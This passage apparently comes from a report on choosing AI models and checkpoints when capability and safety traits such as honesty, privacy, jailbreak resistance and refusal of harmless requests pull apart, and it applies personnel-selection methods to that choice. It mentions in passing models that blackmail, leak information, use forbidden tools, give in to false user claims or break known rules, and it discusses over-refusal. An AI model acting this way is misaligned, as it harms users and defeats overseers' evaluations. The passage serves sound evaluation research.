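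Candidates will show a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests if they differ mainly in caution, but not if they differ mainly in judgment. If user approval decides between candidates with equally good judgment, the more permissive one is likely to win, because most users ask harmless questions. A model can do well at both tasks, as GPT-5 did by scoring above the average of the 20 best models on each.

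Those 20 models also illustrate how selecting on a sum can exaggerate a conflict between two traits. Deniz and colleagues ranked models by the average of nine scores. Among the top 20, the correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, calculated from the published scores, is −0.66, compared with −0.39 in the full set. Some of the difference may be chance, especially since several of the 20 are closely related, but someone who studied only those models would think the two traits conflict much more than they do.

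Privacy scores correlated only weakly with the other eight scores, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.13. They fell by at least two points between generations in five of the seven model families that Deniz and colleagues compared. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the privacy score fell by 21.7 points while the overall score rose by 3.8. A buyer who upgraded because of the overall score would not have learned from it that privacy had declined.

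### Explaining a negative correlation

Capability and safety can be negatively correlated across released models even if improving one never harms the other. Suppose a sample consists of two equally large groups, and the correlation within each is $r_w$. If the second group's averages are $d_C$ standard deviations higher on capability and $d_S$ higher on safety, the correlation in the whole sample is

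$$r=\frac{r_w+d_C\,d_S/4}{\sqrt{(1+d_C^2/4)(1+d_S^2/4)}}.$$

The groups might be two generations of models, with capability and safety unrelated within each. If the newer generation is 2 standard deviations more capable and 1 standard deviation less safe, perhaps because developers rushed that year, the correlation across both generations is −0.32. If it is instead 1 standard deviation safer, the correlation is +0.32.

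The groups might also be two developers. Suppose each developer's more capable models tend to be safer, with a correlation of +0.3. If one developer's models are on average 2 standard deviations more capable and 2 less safe than the other's, the correlation across both developers' models is −0.35.

A buyer who picks the most capable model across both developers will usually end up with the less safe developer's product, so the −0.35 is relevant to that choice. For a developer choosing among its own candidates, the relevant figure is +0.3, and holding back capability for the sake of safety would be a mistake.

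Chance is the simplest explanation for the audit's correlation of −0.44, because the interval includes zero. Detecting a true correlation of −0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 independent models, and models from one developer are far from independent. The mix of developers doesn't seem enough to explain the result on its own, because when Wang and colleagues drew groups of 21 models from the larger panel with the original mix, the typical correlation was −0.17. Release date fits the results better, since the newer models show no negative relationship, but the data don't establish that explanation either.

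Release decisions are the hardest explanation to check, because outsiders never see the rejected candidates. If developers accept a weaker score on capability or safety when the other is strong, a correlation near zero among released models, like PropensityBench's, could hide a clearly positive one among all the candidates. The opposite error is also possible. Hardly anyone has published the scores needed to tell, so people can use release decisions to explain away almost any inconvenient result, much as Berkson's paradox was used for Google's programmers.

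There is good evidence of a real trade-off only between caution and helpfulness. No study described here establishes that training a model to be more capable makes it more likely to blackmail, leak information or use forbidden tools.

### Whether capability brings good conduct along

There is a reasonable case that it does. Much bad conduct comes from not understanding a situation, and more capable models understand more. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people who can't safely use the usual remedies, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. They graded, among other things, whether the person could act on the advice and whether it was safe to follow. Across the 15 models, these two grades have a correlation of 0.92, calculated from the published averages. The four weakest models were also the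 four least safe. (One AI judge gave both grades, which may have raised the correlation.)

Reasoning may help as well. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques, and the three safest all reason before answering. Larger models can also take less computation to correct, relative to their size. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained models of different sizes until they met a fixed safety target. The computation needed to correct risky stated preferences grew as the 0.48th power of size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, and the results for sycophancy were inconclusive.

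Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't follow capability. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more usable advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 2.92 out of 5), but its advice was slightly less safe (2.86 against 2.95). No model averaged above 3.1 for safety. Their conclusion is too strong for the whole field, since capability and safety have a correlation of about 0.65 even among the 11 best models, but it does hold for a buyer choosing between those two Claude models.

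Choosing a larger model can also improve one trait while making another worse. Canale cites a study of Qwen models that handle images, in which the larger model relied on language shortcuts less often than the smaller one (4.7% against 27.5%) but gave in to users' false suggestions about images more often (95.3% against 72.4%).

Both cases are probably right, but about different failures. Capability helps when a model does harm because it has misread the situation, especially among weak models. It helps much less when the model knows the rule and breaks it anyway, as in PropensityBench, or when the developer never worked on the trait. The large differences between developers' models with equal knowledge suggest that avoiding this second kind of failure depends mostly on what the developer chose to train for.

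## Ways of selecting that protect traits outside the score

More capable models don't reliably behave better, so a developer who wants an honest model has to consider honesty when choosing between models. The methods for doing this differ in how much benchmark performance the developer gives up, how much testing they need, and how well they work when the honesty test is poor.

### Five rules for the same 20 checkpoints

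Suppose again that a developer has 20 checkpoints whose scores and honesty are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. The table shows how far above the pool average the chosen checkpoint is expected to be, in standard deviations. The third column assumes a perfect test of honesty, and the fourth assumes a test with a reliability of 0.5, which means half the variation in its results is chance.

| Rule | Score | Honesty, perfect test | Honesty, noisy test |
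|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score among those that test above average on honesty | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Most honest of the five highest scorers | 1.21 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Highest sum of score and honesty, weighted equally | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| Most honest | 0 | 1.87 | 1.32 |

With standard deviations of 2 points in accuracy and 4 in honesty, as before, a developer who takes the most honest of the five top-scoring checkpoints gives up 1.3 points of accuracy and gains 4.7 points of honesty compared with taking the top scorer. Choosing by the equally weighted sum does better on both. Shortlisting throws out the sixth-best scorer even if it is by far the most honest, and ignores score differences among the five that remain. If the correlation between accuracy and honesty is −0.3, the top scorer is 0.56 standard deviations less honest than average, while the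 checkpoint chosen by the sum is still 1.10 standard deviations above average on each.

Hiring simulations in Ock and Oswald's *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (2018) gave a similar result. Adding up applicants' scores on all the tests usually produced better hires and more overall value than using multiple hurdles, where applicants must pass each test to take the next. Employers often use hurdles anyway because then they don't have to give every test to every applicant.

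That saving can make up the difference. A developer who tests the honesty of five checkpoints instead of 20 can ask each of them four times as many questions for the same money. Lengthening a test by a factor of $k$ raises its reliability from $R$ to

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},$$

which here takes 0.5 to 0.8. Shortlisting then gains 1.04 on honesty instead of 0.82. Its two gains add up to 2.25, the same total as the equally weighted sum achieves with the shorter test. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* treats the choice as a question of cost, and varies both the value of better performance and the price of an interview, from $200 to $900. When a trait takes days of expert work to assess, shortlisting is probably the only practical option.

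With a perfect test, a minimum standard never selects a checkpoint of below-average honesty, while shortlisting does so one time in 32 and the sum one time in 21. With the noisy test, however, the minimum selects one 25% of the time, compared with 17% for shortlisting and 15% for the sum, because it doesn't distinguish candidates that barely passed from those that passed easily. Even with a perfect test, a minimum low enough for nine in ten candidates to meet raises honesty by only about 0.2 standard deviations. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about employers who set a very low cutoff on an ability test and so lose most of what the test could have gained them.

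### Listing the trade-offs before choosing one

Equal weights are only one option, and a single total doesn't show how other weights would have changed the results. *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) gives employers a method for comparing weightings. It calculates a range of Pareto-optimal weightings, meaning that no other weights would improve one outcome without worsening another. The employer then picks one.

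Their example concerns an employer that hires 15% of its applicants with four methods: an ability test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness questionnaire and a life-history questionnaire. The employer wants good performance, but also wants to hire Black and White applicants at similar rates. The calculation produced 21 trade-offs, including these:

| Expected performance of hires, in standard deviations above average | Black hiring rate divided by White hiring rate | Weight on the ability test |
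|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 28% |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0% |

An employer who moves from the first row to the second loses 5% of the gain in performance and hires 51% more Black applicants. Careless weights can lower performance without improving the ratio, and the worst way to reach a ratio of 0.48 yields a performance of 0.52 instead of 0.74.

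The first small step away from the maximum is usually cheap, and the 20 checkpoints show why. When score and honesty are unrelated and perfectly measured, the best available gains $g_S$ in score and $g_H$ in honesty lie on a quarter circle,

$$g_S^2+g_H^2=i^2,$$

where $i$ is the top scorer's selection intensity, 1.87. A developer who gives up 5% of the gain in score gets 31% of the largest possible gain in honesty. In points, that is about 0.2 of accuracy for 2.3 of honesty. The price rises with each further step, and a developer near the other end of the curve pays a lot of accuracy for very little honesty.

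Sometimes a mixture of measures improves both validity and the hiring ratio. *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2008) reports a validity of 0.51 and a hiring ratio of 0.23 for an ability test alone. Weighting the test 20% and a structured interview 80% raises the validity to 0.55 and the ratio to 0.43.

A developer with a finished pool can skip the optimization and cross out every candidate that another beats on both qualities. Among the five hypothetical checkpoints A to E, this leaves B, with 72% accuracy and 90% honest answers, and E, with 78% and 86%. The developer must still decide whether six more points of accuracy are worth losing four points of honesty, but the method rules out D, which E beats on both.

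The calculated curves depend on estimates of how well each test predicts performance and how the tests correlate. De Corte and colleagues found that their weights still worked well when these values varied somewhat. Larger errors can change the results. In a battery of six hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues calculated that dropping the ability test would lower validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the newer ones.

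It also helps to fix the weights before seeing the results, because a developer who sets them afterward can find a weighting that favors almost any checkpoint left on the list. De Corte and colleagues note that some organizations have to tell applicants the weights in advance.

### When an extra test makes the choice worse

Adding an honesty test to a benchmark index seems harmless, but *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* found that a second valid test can make a battery predict worse than the first test alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) traced this to the common practice of weighting the tests equally. If two tests have validities $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other, their equally weighted sum has a validity of

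$$\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r_{12})}}.$$

In the hiring example of De Corte and colleagues, a life-history questionnaire has a validity of 0.28 for task performance and a conscientiousness questionnaire 0.18, before any corrections. The two correlate at 0.51, so their equally weighted sum has a validity of 0.26, slightly below the life-history questionnaire alone. Even the best possible weights would give only about 0.28, because the two questionnaires overlap so much.

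Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, showed that whether a new test improves prediction depends on the balance between its validity and its overlap with the existing tests. By the formula above, a test unrelated to the first one helps if it has at least 41% of the first one's validity, while a test that correlates with it at 0.8 needs about 90%. A benchmark index of many similar coding tests therefore gains little validity from one more, and could lose some if the tests are weighted equally.

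Another drawback of weights chosen purely for prediction is that they can be negative. In the battery of six hiring methods, the best weights for predicting performance are −0.04 for conscientiousness and −0.13 for a test of judgment. An employer who used them would mark people down for being conscientious. Similarly, an AI developer who chose weights to predict user approval might end up penalizing candor. De Corte and colleagues' computer program lets employers rule out negative weights.

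### Choosing by the worst answers

An average score can hide rare but serious failures, so *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) selects a model by a minimum score that at least 90% of its answers should reach. The study compared 24 candidates, combining six open models of modest size with two sets of standing instructions and two levels of randomness in the answers. The prompts came from 11 benchmarks of safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factuality and appropriate refusal. Three AI judges graded each answer from 0 to 100, and the answer's score was the median grade minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest grades.

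StepCOPS first uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate, set at the level that 7.5% of its answers fall below. It then checks each floor on 2,500 fresh prompts. If a tenth of a candidate's answers really fell below its floor, about 250 would do so in the check. With $X$ answers actually below it, the evidence for the floor is

$$p=P\big(\text{Binomial}(2500,\,0.10)\le X\big),$$

and a smaller $p$ is better. The candidate that StepCOPS eventually chose had a proposed floor of 62.4 and only 209 answers below it, which gives a $p$ of 0.0029.

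With 24 candidates, some floors would pass by luck at the usual limit of 0.05. StepCOPS therefore ranks the candidates from lowest $p$ to highest and applies a limit of 0.05/24 to the first, 0.05/23 to the second and so on, stopping at the first failure. It then picks the candidate with the highest certified floor, or none if no certified floor is high enough. Its choice ranked tenth and passed the limit of 0.0033 for that rank. A simpler correction that holds every candidate to 0.05/24, or 0.0021, would have rejected it. Under the method's assumptions, there is at least a 95% probability that all the certified floors are correct.

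| Choice | Average score | Level that 90% of answers reach |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 82.4 | 49.6 |
| Highest estimated floor, without a fresh check | 79.1 | 60.7 |
| StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 |

The candidate with the highest average ranked only 18th by its weaker answers. Over 500 repetitions, StepCOPS gave up 3.8 points of average score and gained 15.5 points at the lower end. It declined to choose in 2.4% of the repetitions. The middle row shows that most of the improvement comes from looking at the weaker answers, even without certification. But that simpler rule estimated its winner's floor at 62.6, almost two points too high, because of the winner's curse.

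Much of the gain came from the instructions and the randomness setting. The top candidate by average was a Qwen model with standard instructions and moderate randomness. With safety instructions and low randomness, the same model averaged 78.2, and 90% of its answers scored at least 63.9. So a user of the most capable model may be able to improve its weakest answers without switching models. The conflict between average and floor also depends on which candidates are compared. Shihab and colleagues found no conflict in an earlier trial with a few candidates from one model family, and there may also be none among checkpoints of a single run.

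The 95% guarantee covers only the judges' grades. Rewording a refusal without changing its meaning moved the combined score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases, and judges that all miss the same kind of flaw will certify a floor that people would reject. The floor also doesn't measure how bad the lowest tenth of answers are, so a model that gives dangerous advice once in 100 answers can still have an excellent floor.

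### Drawing lots among near-equals

When the leaders' scores differ only by luck, a buyer might as well pick among them at random, but the buyer first has to know which models are tied. Xu and colleagues also used their random draws of tasks to work out the range of ranks each model usually held, and they grouped models whose ranges overlapped. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the leading group had 13 entries. Each of the two leaders kept first place in only about 30% of the draws, while the third-placed model took it in 26%. The leading group had more than one member on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

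Drawing at random from the top scorers, instead of taking the highest, reduces the damage to a hidden trait only in proportion to the reduction in benefit. Take the 20 checkpoints with a correlation of −0.3 between skill and honesty and a test with a reliability of 0.2. The top scorer is on average 1.67 points more accurate than the pool and 1.00 points less honest. A checkpoint drawn at random from the top five is on average 1.09 points more accurate and 0.65 points less honest. The random draw therefore loses 0.6 points of accuracy and recovers about 0.35 points of honesty, which is about the same ratio as the top scorer's gain in accuracy to its loss of honesty.

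Drawing lots helps more when the tied models have equal knowledge and differ mainly in how often they guess. The top scorer is then likely to be the model that guesses most, while a random draw gets one that guesses an average amount. Drawing lots also removes the reward for tuning a model to the test to gain half a point, because a lead that small no longer affects which model is chosen.

A buyer with a usable honesty test should break the tie with it. The top scorer on that test among 13 tied models is expected to be 1.67 standard deviations more honest than their average if the test is perfectly reliable, or 1.18 if its reliability is 0.5. A model drawn at random is expected to be no more honest than average. A tie may only mean that the benchmark was too short, because a poor benchmark produces large groups of tied models whose real skill differs a lot.

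Testers who accept ties in a ranking can save money for other tests. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) presents a method that lets them check the ranking at any time without raising the risk of false conclusions. They can stop once there is enough data to tell, for example, whether a model belongs in the top three, and spend the remaining money on tests of honesty or safety.

### Trial periods, held-out tests and tests that can stop a release

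Employers often make the final hiring decision only after seeing someone at work. The method of De Corte and colleagues also covers employers that admit applicants to training after a first screen and keep those who do well. A trial shows more of a person's typical behavior than an exam does, and it can do the same for a model.

The developers of Paritok-4B, a model that shortens text for coding agents, used a trial of this kind. They compared five late checkpoints on 100 held-out samples and found them close on every measure. According to *Paritok-4B* (2026), they then tried the checkpoints on real traffic and released the only one that passed all four practical tests, although the published measures favored a different one. The last checkpoint had mixed up two of its compression settings. With only four tests, though, a single winner could be due to chance. If all five checkpoints had an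 80% chance of passing each test, exactly one would pass all four about a quarter of the time. Since the five were nearly tied on the held-out samples, the developers risked little by relying on the trial.

Held-out tests give an unbiased measure of the winner after the choice is made. In *PragReST*, the set used for selection shared no questions with the training data or the final benchmarks. A held-out test can also reveal improvements that exist only on the chosen benchmarks, as the hidden benchmarks did in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. It stays reliable only while nobody acts on the results. If a developer sees a bad result and picks another checkpoint, the held-out test has become part of the selection.

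*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) combines minimum standards with a held-out check to select models that control robots. A checkpoint qualifies if it succeeds at no more than 10% of the tasks it is supposed to stop doing and loses no more than ten percentage points on the others. The developers pick the qualifying checkpoint that does best on the tasks it should still do, then look at the held-out results. If no checkpoint qualifies, they gradually relax the standards until one does. That suits an experiment, which needs a result to report, but a company using the same rule would always have a checkpoint to release, even if none met the original standards.

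A blocking evaluation is a test that can stop a model's release regardless of the model's other scores. OpenAI gave its tests of personality and deception this power after the GPT-4o episode. Such a rule is hard to keep when a launch depends on it, as the developers of a small Tamil language model found. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that they set their rule in advance. A checkpoint had to translate about as well as an earlier version, use tools at least as well, and pass every question about its identity and about users in crisis.

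No checkpoint met the standard. Several failed only one question, by agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma. The developers waived that question, chose one of these checkpoints and reported that the released model still has the fault. The fault seems minor, but a minimum that the developer can waive is in effect a heavily weighted score, so strength elsewhere can make up for failing it.

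Developers will face this pressure more often as they add tests. If each of ten blocking tests wrongly fails 5% of acceptable models, about 40% of acceptable models fail at least one. A second round of testing can identify these false alarms, provided the developer decides beforehand how many times a model can be tested, since a test that can be repeated until a model passes will block very few models.

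### What the extra tests cost

Detecting rare faults takes many tests. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that makes a false report once in 500 sessions, a tester has to examine about 1,500 sessions. StepCOPS needs 6,500 prompts per candidate, or 156,000 answers for the pool of 24, each graded three times. With 500 prompts in the second stage instead of 2,500, it selected no model in 18.4% of repetitions, and the average floor fell from 62.4 to 55.1.

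In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to compare models where nobody has built a safety benchmark, for example for public services in Norwegian. One AI model plays a user and probes the candidate over several turns, and another grades how severe any failure was. In their standard setup, these two models together use slightly more text than the candidate, so testing uses roughly twice as much text as the candidate's answers alone.

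Single runs were very noisy. On an eight-scenario test scored out of 100, one run of a safe model differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points on average. The average of nine runs differed by 0.9, but those nine were among the ten, so the two averages could hardly differ much. If the runs are independent, the average of nine would typically be about 3 points from the long-run value, and a 5-point difference between two models on such a short test could easily be chance.

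Gautam and colleagues also compared two model families, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored higher than Gemma (43.7 to 37.7) and failed critically in fewer cases (15.3% to 22.8%). But Borealis had more critical failures on the scenarios about language. An agency that writes letters to the public and one that answers health questions might reasonably choose different models, but they could not see why from a single total score.

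A test can be too harsh to help anyone choose between models. When Gautam and colleagues probed the safe models with a very strong model, it pushed all of them toward failure, and the differences between them disappeared. Such a test may still be useful for finding faults to repair. At the other extreme, their weakest grader rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or harmless.

### Traits that become targets and traits left out

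Once an honesty test affects which model a company releases, its staff have a reason to raise models' scores, which may be easier than making the models more honest. A developer can check for this with a second honesty test that doesn't affect the choice. If the first test has a reliability of 0.5 and the developer picks the checkpoint that scores highest on it from a shortlist of five, that checkpoint will score about 6.6 points above average on the first test and should score about 3.3 points above average on an equally reliable second test. If the lead on the second test is close to zero over several releases, staff are probably optimizing for the first test.

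Each trait added to the total also weakens selection on the rest. If a developer adds up $m$ unrelated measures with equal weights, the expected gain on each is $i/\sqrt{m}$. With 20 candidates, that is 1.32 standard deviations for two measures, 0.93 for four and 0.62 for nine.

Something will still be missing from the total, and a longer list of measures can make that trait worse. If an unmeasured trait has the same correlation $r$ with each of the $m$ measures, its expected shift is

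$$i\,r\sqrt{m}$$

standard deviations. At a correlation of −0.2, choosing by one score costs the trait 0.37 standard deviations, while choosing by the sum of four costs it 0.75. This could happen to a developer who adds three safety tests that all reward caution and doesn't check how often the model refuses harmless requests. If the correlations are positive, the longer list helps the missing trait by the same amount. The traits most in need of a separate check are therefore those that several of the chosen measures might work against.
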